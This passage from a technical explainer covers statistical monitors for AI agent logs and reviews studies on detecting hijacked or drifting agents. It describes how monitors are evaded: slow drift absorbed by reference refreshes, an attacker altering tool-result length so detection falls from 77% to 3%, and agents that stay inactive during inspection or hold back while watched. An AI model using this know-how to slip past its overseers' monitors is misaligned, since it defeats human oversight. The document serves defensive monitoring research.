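2. Rank the new session among all sessions so far. Its conformal p-value is the fraction of sessions that are at least as strange, with ties broken at random.
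3. Multiply the running score by f(p), where f is a function whose average between 0 and 1 is one, such as f(p) = 1/(2√p).
4. Raise an alarm when the running score reaches 1/α.

If the sessions are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so the factor that multiplies the score averages one and Ville's inequality applies. For example, if the 100th session is the third strangest so far, its p-value is between 0.02 and 0.03, and the session multiplies the score by about 3.2. A session in the middle of the ranking multiplies it by 0.71.

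*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents this as a way to detect distribution shift in deployed learning systems. An operator can check the software by shuffling old sessions, which makes them exchangeable. On shuffled data, the martingales in *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) fall in value, as they should.

The false-alarm bound is exact even with very few past sessions, but a departure may then go undetected. Departed sessions join the group used for ranking, so later ones gradually stop looking strange. If every departed session is stranger than every normal one and the betting restarts when the departure begins, the score reaches the 1% alarm threshold at about the third departed session after 100 normal sessions, but after only five normal sessions its logarithm peaks at about 2.1 nats on average, less than half the level required for an alarm.

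### Cross-parsing new logs with old phrases

Compression can provide the strangeness score. In 1993, Ziv and Merhav proposed describing a new log with pieces of an old one. Their method finds the longest string at the start of the new log that also occurs somewhere in the old log, cuts it off as a phrase, and repeats on the rest. An action that never occurs in the old log becomes its own phrase. If the agent still behaves as before, the phrases are few and long.

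In this example, the old log is the 12 actions from the LZ78 example: read, read, run, search, run, read, read, run, read, read, run, search. The table shows how the method divides two possible new logs.

| New log, with bars between phrases | Phrases |
|---|---|
| run, search, run, read, read, run, read, read, run \| read, read, run | 2 |
| run \| write \| run \| run, read \| write \| read, run \| run, search \| write \| read | 9 |

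For c phrases in a log of N actions, c × ln(N)/N estimates how many nats per action the best code for the old source would use on the new log. Here the estimates are 0.41 and 1.86. Subtracting the new log's entropy, which LZ78 can estimate from that log alone, gives estimates of the KL divergence, here −0.48 and 0.73 nats. KL divergence is never negative, so 12 actions are too few for this method.

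*On the Ziv-Merhav theorem beyond Markovianity* (Barnfield, Grondin and colleagues, 2023) proves that the first estimate converges to the right value as both logs grow. The proof assumes that both sources are stationary and the new one is ergodic, and it limits how strongly distant parts of a log can depend on each other. Markov chains of any finite order qualify, as do some sources with longer memory. If the new agent produces a string that the old one never could, the estimate grows without limit.

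A variant cuts each phrase at the shortest string that does not occur in the old log. *On the Ziv-Merhav theorem beyond Markovianity II* (2023) notes that this variant is closer to a method people sometimes use, which joins the two logs end to end and applies Lempel–Ziv parsing to the result. *Ziv-Merhav estimation for hidden-Markov processes* (2024) extends the theory of this variant to agents with hidden modes.

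*Data compression and learning in time sequences analysis* reports that Ziv and Merhav described the convergence as "almost exponential", much faster than that of LZ77, an earlier Lempel–Ziv compressor. However, none of these theorems gives an alarm threshold for a log of a particular length. One solution is to set aside an old log as the dictionary and use the number of phrases per action as the strangeness score in the conformal test. The false-alarm bound then holds if the sessions are exchangeable, even if the estimate is inaccurate.

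### Learning what to look for in text and images

Some outputs have no natural alphabet. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, monitor text and images with the help of a calibration set, a sample of normal observations. Before each new observation, the monitor chooses a function f that should have higher values after a change. Its next factor is

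1 + λ × [f(new observation) − average of f over the calibration set]

where λ limits the size of the bet. The monitor combines these factors with the Shiryaev–Roberts rule.

The average over the calibration set is an estimate, so the guarantee on average run length holds only in the limit as the set grows. The proof also requires independent observations. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, 30 calibration examples were enough to control false alarms.

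Thirty calibration sessions can be too few. Suppose f is one if a session includes a web search and zero otherwise, and 30% of normal sessions include one. About one in six calibration sets of 30 sessions will have six or fewer with a search, giving an estimated rate of 20% or less. A monitor that always used this f, with λ at 0.5, would then have an average factor of at least 1.05 on normal sessions, so its score would grow.

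The method works better than this because it learns f by comparing earlier and later parts of the live stream. It never uses the calibration set to choose f, so its bets can't target errors in the calibration average. A KT predictor tested against a learned reference does eventually bet on the reference's errors, because its estimates converge to the agent's true normal frequencies.

Zhou and colleagues tried four ways of choosing f. The first used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text or image. The second passed the embeddings through a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks data into simpler components, and used the resulting features. The third used yes-or-no questions that a language model proposed, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere. The fourth was an ensemble that averaged the embedding-based and question-based detectors.

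| Data | Change | Fastest of the new methods |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | share mentioning atmosphere rises from 52% to 88% | questions |
| Bird photographs | share with yellow bills rises from 17% to 64% | ensemble |
| Clinical notes drafted by AI, with doctors' edits | known update of the AI system | ensemble and embeddings |

In the reviews test, a fixed monitor built to look for atmosphere was slow to detect the change, even though its designers knew what the change would be. They had described it with sample texts, but the resulting direction in the embedding space matched the real change poorly. In the clinical data, from a hospital department in San Francisco, the questions were slower than the embeddings but more useful to the staff, because they showed that doctors now made fewer edits to restructure notes or remove unnecessary content.

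### Frozen anchors

An operator can sometimes build a reference that has no estimation error. Li's *Who Drifted* does this for language-model judges, whose scores can fall either because the product got worse or because the judge changed. The method keeps a fixed set of old outputs with human ratings, called anchors, and has the current judge score a randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals. Changes in the product can't affect the anchors, so a change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings must come from the judge.

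Before monitoring begins, the original judge scores every anchor. The average gap is then a known number, not an estimate from a sample. (This is exact only if the judge gives the same output the same score each time. A judge that samples its answers would leave a small error in the average.)

Li tested the method on 60 simulated streams from each of two datasets, one of assistant responses and one of summaries. Each stream had 1,200 items, and the change came at item 300. The real change was a switch of judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most scores slightly.

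| Monitor | False alarms | Switch detected, responses | Switch detected, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors with an e-process | 3% on both | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Rolling test at 5% | 75% and 67% | 73% | 83% |
| Page–Hinkley, calibrated | 8% and 3% | 8% | 40% |

Page–Hinkley is related to CUSUM, and Li set the Page–Hinkley threshold using another 60 unchanged streams. The comparison with these two detectors lists the e-process at 97% on the responses, not 60 of 60. The e-process had a guaranteed false-alarm level of 10%, so its false-alarm rate of 3% is within the guarantee.

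Detection required many anchors. With 200 anchors and a check every five items, the median delay on the responses was 498 items. With 50 anchors and a check every 20 items, the method detected only 7% of the switches.

Li also gave the judge a stricter prompt, which lowered its scores and made the product seem worse. If the product monitor raised an alarm first, the method waited up to 300 items for an anchor alarm before attributing the drop to the product. It correctly attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the responses and all 120 on the summaries.

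These experiments monitored scores, not actions, but the same idea applies to agents. An operator can regularly rerun a fixed set of tasks in a frozen copy of the environment. If behaviour on these tasks stays the same while the live log changes, the cause is probably a change in the users or the tools.

### Where stationarity is needed

A source is stationary if its statistics don't change over time. How much the monitor relies on stationarity depends on the type of error (false alarm or missed detection) and on whether the reference is known or learned.

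If the operator knows the probability of each action given the history, the false-alarm bound holds even if normal behaviour changes over time, because the average factor is one at every step.

The theorems on detection assume that the agent's behaviour is stationary after it departs from the reference policy. A universal code learns from the agent's past actions, which helps only if later actions resemble them. Suppose an agent replaces half its searches with writes for 50 actions, then replaces all its writes with searches for the next 50, and keeps alternating. Its long-run action frequencies match the reference policy exactly, and 50 actions are too few for the KT monitor to raise an alarm, so the monitor will probably miss this departure.

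With a learned reference, normal behaviour must also keep the same action probabilities as in the old log in each context that the reference distinguishes. The next three cases show the difference this makes.

**A new user population.** Suppose half of the agent's tasks are programming and half are research. It reads 50% of the time in both. In programming it searches 22% of the time, writes 19% and runs code 9%, while in research it searches 38%, writes 11% and runs code 1%. Its overall frequencies equal the reference policy's. If new users then raise the share of programming to 80%, the overall frequencies differ from the old ones by 0.011 nats per action. A KT monitor with the old frequencies as its reference raises an alarm after about 1,200 actions, although the agent handles each type of task as before. A reference with separate probabilities for each task type is still correct and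 gives no evidence of a departure.

If the provider replaces the model, an alarm is correct because the old reference no longer describes the agent. For a planned update, the operator can switch references at the same time. A reference based on the new model's token probabilities is ready immediately, while one based on frequencies needs a new log of 750 or 95,000 actions.

Suppose an agent keeps notes between sessions and needs fewer searches as the notes accumulate, so that searches fall from 30% to 20% of its actions and reads rise from 50% to 60%. The new frequencies differ from the old ones by 0.028 nats per action, which triggers an alarm after about 410 actions at the new rates. The sessions aren't exchangeable either, because later ones start with more notes. A frozen copy of the model that receives the same notes is still a valid reference.

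| Reference | New users | Model update | Growing memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy of the model, given the full history | no false alarm | correct alarm | no false alarm |
| Frequencies in old logs | false alarm, unless they are separate for each task type | correct alarm | false alarm |
| Exchangeable sessions | false alarm | correct alarm | false alarm |
| Old and new versions on the same prompts | no false alarm | correct alarm | no false alarm if both get the same notes |

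The frozen copy can miss errors caused by lost instructions, though. Long-running agents often compress their memory, and a summary may drop an instruction such as "never delete files". If the copy receives the same summary, it gives the resulting deletions the same probability as the agent does. Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, propose checking for this kind of loss by comparing what one stage of a system sent with what the next stage received. Their logs contained only one copy of each message, so they couldn't test the check on a real loss, and they didn't measure false-alarm rates or detection delays.

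Xie considers exchangeability hard to justify for deployed language models in general, because users adapt to earlier answers and tools create feedback loops. Conditioning on the history is therefore the better choice when the agent's own action probabilities are available. Conformal tests suit agents that handle many separate, similar tasks and keep no memory.

### Refreshing the reference without hiding a slow departure

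A learned reference has to be replaced when normal behaviour changes. The obvious method, re-estimating it every day from the last week's log, makes a slow departure from normal behaviour part of the reference.

Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions a day and its share of code runs rises by 0.1 percentage points each day, at the expense of reads. After 100 days the share reaches 15%, the full departure in the running example. A reference based on the previous seven days is always about 0.4 points behind, which initially gives 0.00018 nats of evidence per action. This is less than the reference's average error of 0.00021 nats, which is 3/(2 × 7,000) because seven days contain 7,000 actions. A KT score that has run since the first day would probably never trigger an alarm, because its average includes the early days and so lags further behind than the reference. With the original reference,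 the same monitor raises an alarm on about day 19, when code runs make up 6.9% of actions.

The operator should limit the reference's total divergence from the original, because checking only the size of each refresh can miss a large cumulative change. The total can grow faster than the sum of the divergences between successive references. Nine refreshes that each differ from the previous reference by only 0.001 nats can raise the share of code runs from 5% to more than 15%. With a limit of 0.005 nats from the original, the share could reach only about 7% before someone had to approve a further change.

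A safer procedure has four parts:

- Keep the original reference and continue to test against it after every refresh. The operator can give each of the two monitors half of α, or average their scores and raise an alarm only when the average reaches 1/α.
- Refresh after an identified event, such as a model update or a new tool, not on a schedule. Xie notes that after such a change, operators may have to suspend old calibration guarantees and rebuild them.
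- Learn the new reference only from sessions that someone has reviewed, and choose those sessions at random. If reviewers discard every unusual session, the new reference will make rare but normal actions look too improbable.
- Apply the new reference only to future actions, for the same reason that an encoding must be fixed in advance.

While the new log is short, a set of references is safer than a single estimate, and the operator can narrow the set as reviewed sessions accumulate. Human standards can also change. Li recommends periodically relabelling the anchors, because a judge that disagrees with outdated ratings may not have changed.

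Comparing sessions with the original reference will eventually trigger an alarm after any lasting change, including a harmless one. A reviewer should then compare current sessions with the original ones, rather than last week's, and either approve the accumulated change or investigate it. If the reviewer approves it, the current reference becomes the new original. The monitor can't make this decision because a slow departure and a legitimate change in how people use the agent can produce the same log.

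## What has been measured on system logs and AI agents

The delays calculated so far assume departures as tidy as those in the running example. Published experiments give some idea of what real logs are like, but each study in this section tests only one part of the method or a related detector. None tests the complete method on an AI agent's actions, which would mean comparing a universal code with a reference policy after every action.

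### System calls

The idea of catching intruders by learning only normal sequences comes from computer security in the 1990s. A running program constantly makes system calls, which are requests to the operating system, for example to open a file. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Stephanie Forrest and colleagues recorded which calls followed which, within a short window, during normal runs of programs such as the mail program sendmail. They then counted the combinations in a new run that were missing from this record. Several known attacks produced more mismatches than normal use did, even though the record included no attacks.

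The detector checks only whether each combination is in the record and assigns no probabilities, so an attack that uses recorded combinations in unusual proportions produces no mismatches.

Siboni and Cohen's *Anomaly Detection for Individual Sequences with Applications in Identifying Malicious Tools* (2020) describes a method that uses Lempel–Ziv compression to parse normal logs into phrases, estimates the probability of new data from those phrases, and raises an alarm when that probability is low. They applied it to system calls and network traffic, among other data. The Lempel–Ziv code, which is universal, takes the place of the reference policy. The method doesn't compare this code with a second one, so it scores only improbability and can miss a program stuck in a common loop.

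### Agent runs without failure labels

Cho and colleagues provide a similar check for AI agents. A run's replay fitness is the share of its steps that their automaton can follow using only transitions kept from past runs. Calculating it requires no examples of failure.

Replay fitness detects artificial damage well. When Cho and colleagues replaced 10% of a run's actions with random ones from the same alphabet, fitness separated damaged runs from clean ones with an AUROC of at least 0.917, where 0.5 is chance. Changing a single action made 77% to 100% of runs fail the check, depending on the dataset. Deleting a single action was harder to detect and made 61% to 98% of runs fail, which fits the earlier point that omissions leave little trace.

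On real failures, replay fitness had an AUROC of about 0.50. The main reason is that some of these agents normally fail. In the SWE-agent data, 84.3% of runs failed to solve the task, and Cho and colleagues built the automaton from successful and failed runs together. A monitor whose reference includes failed runs should not raise an alarm for an ordinary failure, because the agent is behaving as usual.

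Changing an agent's language model is a real change in the agent, but it barely lowers replay fitness. On tau2-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, Cho and colleagues built automata from the runs of one language model and replayed the runs of another. Average fitness was between 0.962 and 0.990, compared with 1.000 for the same model's runs. The models used nearly the same transitions at different frequencies, so most of the evidence available to a monitor would be in the frequencies.

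Frequency-based scores predict failure better than fitness does in most cases, but the frequency-based scores that Cho and colleagues compared all use labels. The table gives AUROCs for SWE-agent and for SWE-smith, a smaller synthetic set of 500 coding runs.

| Score | Needs failure labels | SWE-agent | SWE-smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay fitness | no | about 0.50 | about 0.50 |
| Cross-entropy under Markov chains | yes | 0.452 | 0.719 |
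| Likelihood ratio, failure to success | yes | 0.626 | 0.711 |
| Classifier on features of each state | yes | 0.799 | 0.703 |

The method in the third row is closest to Wald's test because it compares a model of failed runs with a model of successful ones. It scores only 0.626 on SWE-agent, even though its alternative model is based on real failures. The classifier does better partly because it also uses message lengths and error rates, which the symbols don't include.

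The planning rule suggests why the likelihood ratio does so poorly. Cho and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the next-action probabilities of successful and failed runs in each state. Its average was 0.001 on SWE-agent, 0.014 on the airline tasks of tau2-bench and 0.136 on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. If a failed run supplied evidence at these rates, a 1% alarm would take about 4,600, 330 and 34 actions respectively, even with the alternative known exactly. SWE-agent runs have fewer than 100 steps on average, and the airline runs have about 25. (These divergences are averages over states, which a run does not visit equally often, so the estimates are rough.)

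The relationship between repetition and failure varies by benchmark, so a general rule that failing agents repeat themselves is not a reliable substitute for the labels. On SWE-agent, failed runs contain 2.2 times as many loops as successful ones. On WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, successful runs average 9.9 loops and failed runs 6.4, and a detector that treated loops as a sign of failure would do worse than chance. This supports using a code that can learn either pattern from the log.

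Cho and colleagues also built a live monitor with two fixed rules, one of which limits how often the agent cycles through the same states. On SWE-agent, it raised its alarms after 32% of the run on average. It found 95.5% of the failures, and 85.9% of its alarms were correct. Raising an alarm on every run would find all the failures, and 84.3% of the alarms would be correct. The monitor's F1 score, which combines these two measures, is therefore slightly lower than that of raising an alarm on every run (0.904 against 0.914). The underlying features still contain some information, since early in the run they rank failing runs above passing ones with an AUROC of 0.66.

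### How researchers test agent detectors

Most operators worry about an attacker taking control of an agent, and predicting failure is only a proxy for detecting that. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of systems that look for compromised or anomalous agents in logs. In test sets that also included normal sessions, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples. None of the evaluations varied this share, and six reported no test on data from a second source.

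Trajectory Guard, one of the audited detectors, is built on a recurrent autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress sequences and reconstruct them. Anomalies made up 45.5% of its main test set and all of its external test sets. The external sets could therefore measure how many anomalies it caught but not how often it raised false alarms, and a detector that flagged everything would have scored perfectly on them.

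Another audited system, Skynet, trains its network only on harmless runs and must then detect types of anomaly that are new to it. Its task is to detect an unspecified departure, but the network is not a universal code and its threshold has no guarantee for repeated checks. Judging by Abbasi and colleagues' descriptions, none of the eleven systems compares a universal code with a reference policy. Their audit was not a systematic review, so such a test may exist elsewhere.

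Abbasi and colleagues also ran their own experiments on two benchmarks. AgentDrift has 12,536 synthetic sessions from five domains, such as email and banking. AgentDojo has recorded runs of real language models using tools for banking, travel, office work or Slack, and in some runs the model read planted instructions. They used 392 harmless AgentDojo sessions and 2,294 in which the attacker achieved their goal.

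The experiments compared three kinds of detector. A logistic regression used counts of each tool and general features such as session length, a small recurrent network read the tool names in order, and a text classifier used every word in the log. All three were trained on labelled attacks and scored only finished sessions, so the experiments do not test the sequential method directly. But the problems seen in these experiments also affect detectors that learn only from normal behaviour.

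### Rare attacks

The first problem is that false alarms outnumber correct ones when attacks are rare. Abbasi and colleagues set each trained detector's threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in its training data, then calculated the results if 2% of sessions were attacks. The table applies their rates to 1,000 sessions, 20 of them attacks. The last row shows AlignmentCheck, a prompt from Meta used to have a language model judge whether the agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set. It needs no training on either benchmark and uses its own decision rule.

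| Detector | AUROC | Attacks found, of 20 | False alarms, of 980 | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.879 | 15 | 188 | 7.6% |
| Recurrent network | 0.936 | 14 | 44 | 24% |
| Text classifier | 0.999 | 15 | 0 | at least 77% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | 0.856 | 17 | 217 | 7.3% |

An AUROC of 0.879 sounds respectable, but an analyst using the logistic regression would investigate about 12 harmless sessions for every attack. (The text classifier's near-perfect result has a less flattering explanation, which the transfer experiment below reveals.)

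The share of alarms that are correct depends as much on the type of harmless session as on the share of attacks. The logistic regression flagged 11.8% of ordinary sessions but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that resemble attacks. If all harmless sessions were ordinary, 11.7% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 3.9% if all were hard negatives.

Operators who have no attack examples can set a detector's threshold only by its false-alarm level, so they don't know how many attacks it will miss. Suppose a universal-code test runs on each session separately with a false-alarm level of 1% and catches 80% of attacks. In 1,000 sessions with 20 attacks, it would give 16 correct alarms and at most about 10 false ones. If only one session in 1,000 were an attack, more than 90% of its alarms could be false, even though the test still met its 1% false-alarm level.

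Running one score across all sessions with a lifetime level of 1% avoids this accumulation of false alarms, but normal sessions then dilute the evidence from attacked ones. If attacked sessions follow the running departure and make up 2% of all actions, scattered among normal ones, the mixture's divergence from the reference is only 0.000044 nats per action, so the lower bound on the delay is about 106,000 actions. Restarting the score can isolate a single attacked session only if that session contains enough evidence by itself.

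Hard negatives, which are unusual but legitimate sessions, cause a different problem. If the reference policy gives them their correct probability, the 1% bound on false alarms already accounts for them. A reference learned from too few of these sessions will make them look like departures, and the bound will no longer hold.

### Unseen tools

Abbasi and colleagues next measured what happens when the agent uses tools that were not in the training data. They defined tool coverage as the share of tool calls in the test that used tools from the harmless training sessions. To vary coverage without changing anything else, they hid the names of randomly chosen tools during testing.

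| | All tools known | No tools known |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, AUROC | 0.879 | 0.787 |
| Logistic regression, false-alarm rate | 19% | 66% |
| Recurrent network, AUROC | 0.936 | 0.674 |
| Recurrent network, false-alarm rate | 4.5% | 74% |

A simpler regression that ignored tool names stayed at an AUROC of 0.830 throughout. It outperformed the logistic regression that used tool names once about half of the tool calls involved unknown tools. The ranking of detectors can therefore reverse when the set of tools changes.

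The recurrent network failed because it represented every unknown tool by a set of numbers that training had never adjusted, and these numbers pushed its output strongly towards "attack". Abbasi and colleagues largely fixed this by replacing 20% of the tool names with "unknown" at random during training. The false-alarm rate then stayed between 5% and 7% at every level of coverage. The AUROC still fell from 0.943 to 0.794, because hiding the names removes information.

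A universal-code test has a similar weak point in "other", the symbol reserved for unlisted actions. Suppose the four-action agent's reference gives "other" a probability of 0.001. A fresh KT score gives each of the five symbols a probability of 0.2, so if the first action uses a new tool, the score rises to 0.2/0.001 = 200 and triggers a 1% alarm. The alarm correctly indicates that the new tool was improbable under the reference, but it doesn't show whether anyone has attacked the agent.

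The equivalent of the researchers' fix would be to leave some tools out while learning the reference and measure how often "other" then occurs. This would make false alarms less likely but weaken the evidence from new tools. If "other" had a probability of 0.10, the same new tool would only double a fresh score.

Changing the task had little effect on AgentDrift, where all tasks in a domain share one set of tools. A regression on tool counts alone scored 0.777 on familiar tasks and 0.788 on new ones. In contrast, new tasks had badly hurt Zavrak's detector without text features.

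A detector that can process every input may still need a different threshold in a new domain. Abbasi and colleagues rebuilt a published detector that converts the text of each step into a list of numbers, so it can process the names of tools it has not seen before. They trained it on four domains and tested it on the fifth. It still ranked sessions well (AUROC 0.904 to 0.959), but its false-alarm rate rose from 0.1% to as much as 10.6% in some domains, and in banking it caught only 34.5% of the attacks. The threshold of 1/α in a universal-code test does not depend on training data, but a similar change of domain would make a learned reference wrong.

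### A new benchmark

The hardest test was to train on AgentDrift and look for attacks in AgentDojo. The third column gives the AUROC for this test, and the fourth gives the AUROC after training on other AgentDojo tasks instead.

| Detector | Within AgentDrift | AgentDrift to AgentDojo | Within AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.879 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Recurrent network | 0.936 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
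| Step embeddings | 0.998 | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Text classifier | 0.999 | 0.520 | 0.996 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | 0.856 | 0.930 | no training |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 0.934 | no training |

Every trained detector fell to chance level on AgentDojo. The last column shows that the same detectors could learn AgentDojo when trained on its own data. One model, GPT-4o, produced 81% of the successful attacks there, but the logistic regression still scored only 0.486 after adjusting for this.

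The text classifier had mostly learned artifacts of how the benchmarks were made. In AgentDrift, the token "2026" occurs in 74% of the harmless training sessions and in fewer than 5% of the attacked ones, because the generator used different templates for the two groups. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed strings appears in 99.6% of the successful attacks and in no harmless session. A rule that only searches for those strings has an AUROC of 0.998.

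Leaving attacks out of the training data does not solve this problem. A detector trained only on harmless AgentDrift sessions could learn that normal sessions usually contain "2026" and flag those that don't. It would score very well on that benchmark without having learned anything about how a hijacked agent acts. A convincing test needs harmless and attacked sessions that share the same agent, tasks and templates.

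The result also means that operators should not expect to reuse a reference policy from another system. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools occur in AgentDrift, and about 70% of AgentDojo sessions use none of those 7. A detector with a reference learned from one system would raise an alarm almost immediately on the other, for both harmless sessions and attacks.

AlignmentCheck transferred because it checks whether an action serves the user's request rather than whether it fits a reference policy. With Llama 3.3, it flagged 17% of the harmless AgentDojo sessions, so only about one alarm in ten would be correct at a 2% attack rate. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 4% of those sessions but 31% of the harmless AgentDrift sessions. Meta had also evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, so these results may be optimistic.

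None of these experiments involved an attacker who tries to avoid detection, but one check suggests that such an attacker might succeed. Several detectors relied on the length of tool results, which an attacker can influence. When Abbasi and colleagues altered this length in the attacked sessions, the share caught by the logistic regression fell from 77% to 3%. They did not test whether the altered attacks would still work. A score based only on the agent's actions does not use this length directly, which is another reason to leave tool results out of the alphabet.

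### Auditing a model provider

Two further studies use sequential tests with guaranteed false-alarm levels. In the first, Harris and colleagues consider a company that offers access to an open-source model but may secretly have modified it. This setting suits a reference policy because anyone can download the original model and calculate the probability of each response. In experiments on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B, they report that their test detects hidden modifications sooner than simpler tests while controlling false alarms.

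The test is Wald's likelihood ratio without the lower threshold, so it needs an alternative. Harris and colleagues derive one from the assumption that the provider wants to earn as much of a known reward as possible before the alarm. The alternative multiplies the original probability of each response y to a prompt x by a factor that grows with its reward r:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp[r(x, y)/β] / Z(x)

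Here π_ref is the original model, Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one, and β sets how far the modified model moves from the original. A smaller β means a larger change. The best β for the provider gives the most reward per nat of evidence. Harris and colleagues find it by repeatedly training models and narrowing the range of β.

Dividing by π_ref leaves exp[r(x, y)/β]/Z(x) as the factor that multiplies the score, so for a given prompt the test uses only the response's reward. In the running example, suppose the reward is 1 for running code and 0 for any other action, and β is 0.83. The alternative then raises the probability of running code from 5% to 15%, and the score is multiplied by 3 when the agent runs code and by 0.89 when it does anything else. Like the test built for the original departure, this one cannot detect an agent that replaces searches with writes.

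Harris and colleagues prove that their test eventually detects any modification that is optimal for the assumed reward, even when several are equally good. But a provider with another motive, such as saving money with a cheaper version of the model, may change the responses in ways unrelated to that reward. The experiment therefore supports likelihood-ratio monitoring of language models when the auditor knows the provider's goal. It does not test how well a universal code would do without that knowledge.

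### One guessed violation rate or many

The second study, *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026), compares a specified alternative with a mixture on a live agent. For each task, it monitors only whether the agent violated a security goal. The reference is a violation rate that the operator accepts.

Singh first shows that monitoring has to continue after an agent has passed its tests. An adversary who stays inactive during inspection produces the same test results as no adversary, so no statistical test can tell the two apart in that period. In an experiment on AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent based on GPT-4.1 mini passed the assessment in all 48 trials. Each trial then branched into two runs of four more tasks, one with an active attack and one without. The agent violated the security goal in 96 of 192 tasks under attack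 and in none of the 191 completed tasks without one. This is good evidence for dropping the lower threshold of Wald's test, at which the monitor would accept the reference policy and stop.

A monitor that continues still needs an alternative model. Suppose the accepted violation rate is 22.5%, as in one of the study's robot simulations, and the operator builds the likelihood ratio for an alternative rate of 88%. Each violation then multiplies the score by 0.88/0.225 = 3.9, and each clean task multiplies it by 0.12/0.775 = 0.155. If an agent violates the goal in every second task, each pair of tasks multiplies the score by 0.61, so the score falls towards zero even though the agent's violation rate is more than twice the accepted one.

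The break-even rate in this example is 57.8%. At any steady rate below that, the score drifts down and the monitor will probably never raise an alarm. Excess violations then grow in proportion to the length of the deployment, by up to about 35 for every 100 tasks.

Singh replaces the single guess with the average of many likelihood ratios. For a deployment of H tasks, the monitor uses H equally weighted rates, evenly spaced between the accepted rate and 100%. The KT estimator for two symbols is a similar average that also covers rates below the accepted one. One of the monitor's rates is close to 50%, where the divergence from 22.5% is 0.18 nats per task. With H = 100 and a false-alarm level of 1%, the agent that violates the goal in every second task would trigger an alarm within about 50 tasks.

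The average also limits the harm from an adversary who changes the rate at will. Suppose that after t tasks the agent has exceeded the accepted rate by x. The likelihood ratio for the observed rate is then at least 2tx² in nats, and the mixture contains a nearby candidate with weight 1/H. If there has been no alarm, 2tx² can be at most about ln(H/α). The number of excess violations is tx, so it cannot be much larger than the square root of ½t × ln(H/α). Singh proves the exact version, in which p₀ is the accepted rate:

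excess violations ≤ √{½H [ln(H/α) + (1 − p₀)/(4p₀)]} + 1

The extra fraction allows for rates that fall between two candidates, and the 1 covers the violation that triggers the alarm. The bound holds for every possible sequence of outcomes, and so for any adversary strategy, as long as the alarm stops the agent permanently.

With p₀ at 22.5% and α at 1%, the bound is about 23 excess violations in 100 tasks and 272 in 10,000. The monitor built for 88% could allow about 3,500 in 10,000. Singh also calculated the exact excess over 100 tasks in two robot simulations. In the first, it was 13.7 with the mixture and 35.2 with the single alternative. In the second, it was 14.5 with the mixture and 24.4 with the single alternative.

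The live test used 48 matched deployments of 24 AgentDojo tasks each. The attacker knew the monitor's rule and could see its current score.

| Monitor | Average violations per deployment |
|---|---|
| None | 12.00 |
| Single alternative | 4.71 |
| Mixture of rates | 3.81 |

The mixture did slightly better than the other monitor, with a 95% interval for the difference of 0.42 to 1.35 violations. A badly chosen alternative can do only a little harm over 24 tasks. The mixture raised an alarm and stopped the agent in 45 of the 48 deployments.

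Much of the reduction came from the agent doing less work. It completed an average of 12.2 tasks before the run ended or the alarm went off, instead of 24. At the unmonitored rate of one violation every two tasks, that would have produced about 6.1 violations. The further drop to 3.8 suggests that the attacker also held back while the monitor was running.

There were no false alarms in 48 deployments without an attack, but with so few deployments the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%.

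This study is the closest in this section to the main method. It averages over alternatives and checks after every task, and its guarantee holds throughout the deployment. But its alphabet has only two symbols, and it relies on a trusted program to decide after each task whether a violation has occurred. An operator who had such a program for every kind of harm would need to monitor the agent's actions much less.

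The accepted violation rate also needs to be chosen carefully. In an earlier AgentDojo test, Singh observed no violations in 20 tasks without an attack and set the accepted rate at 16.8%, the upper end of a confidence interval. A monitor using that rate would treat four violations in 24 tasks (16.7%) as normal.

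## Running the monitor and acting on alarms

An operator with a valid score still has to decide which actions to include in it, how many false alarms the reviewers can handle, and what happens after an alarm.

### Session, agent or fleet

A score can cover one session, one agent across all its sessions, or a fleet of agents with the same reference policy. The best choice depends on how long a departure is likely to last and how many agents it affects. If a web page hijacks an agent, the agent may well behave normally again in the next session, so each session should have its own score. Corrupted notes carry over between sessions, so the score should cover all of the agent's sessions. A faulty model update changes every copy at once, so the score should cover the fleet.

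Suppose a fleet has 50 copies of the four-action agent, and an update moves all of them to the running departure. A single KT score computed from every copy's actions reaches the 1% threshold after about 130 actions in total, or about three per copy. If each copy has its own score and the 1% level covers the whole fleet, each score has to reach 5,000, which takes about 190 actions per copy on average.

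If only one copy departs, its own score raises an alarm sooner than the combined score does, still after about 190 of its actions. In the combined log, the other copies' normal actions dilute the evidence, as with the scattered attacks in the previous section, so the departed copy would take at least about 2,100 actions on average before an alarm. To cover both cases, an operator can run both kinds of score and give each half of α. This raises each score's alarm threshold by 0.69 nats, which adds about nine actions when the departure is known.

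### Rare departures and the threshold

Suppose the fleet runs 1,000 sessions a day, each scored separately, and one session in 10,000 departs from the reference policy. If the monitor detects 80% of these departures, it raises 0.08 true alarms a day on average, or one every 12 or 13 days.

| | α = 0.01 | α = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm threshold | 100 | 100,000 |
| False alarms per day, at most | 10 | 0.01 |
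| True alarms per day | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Share of alarms that are correct, at worst | 0.8% | 89% |
| Average delay in actions, departure known | 61 | 152 |
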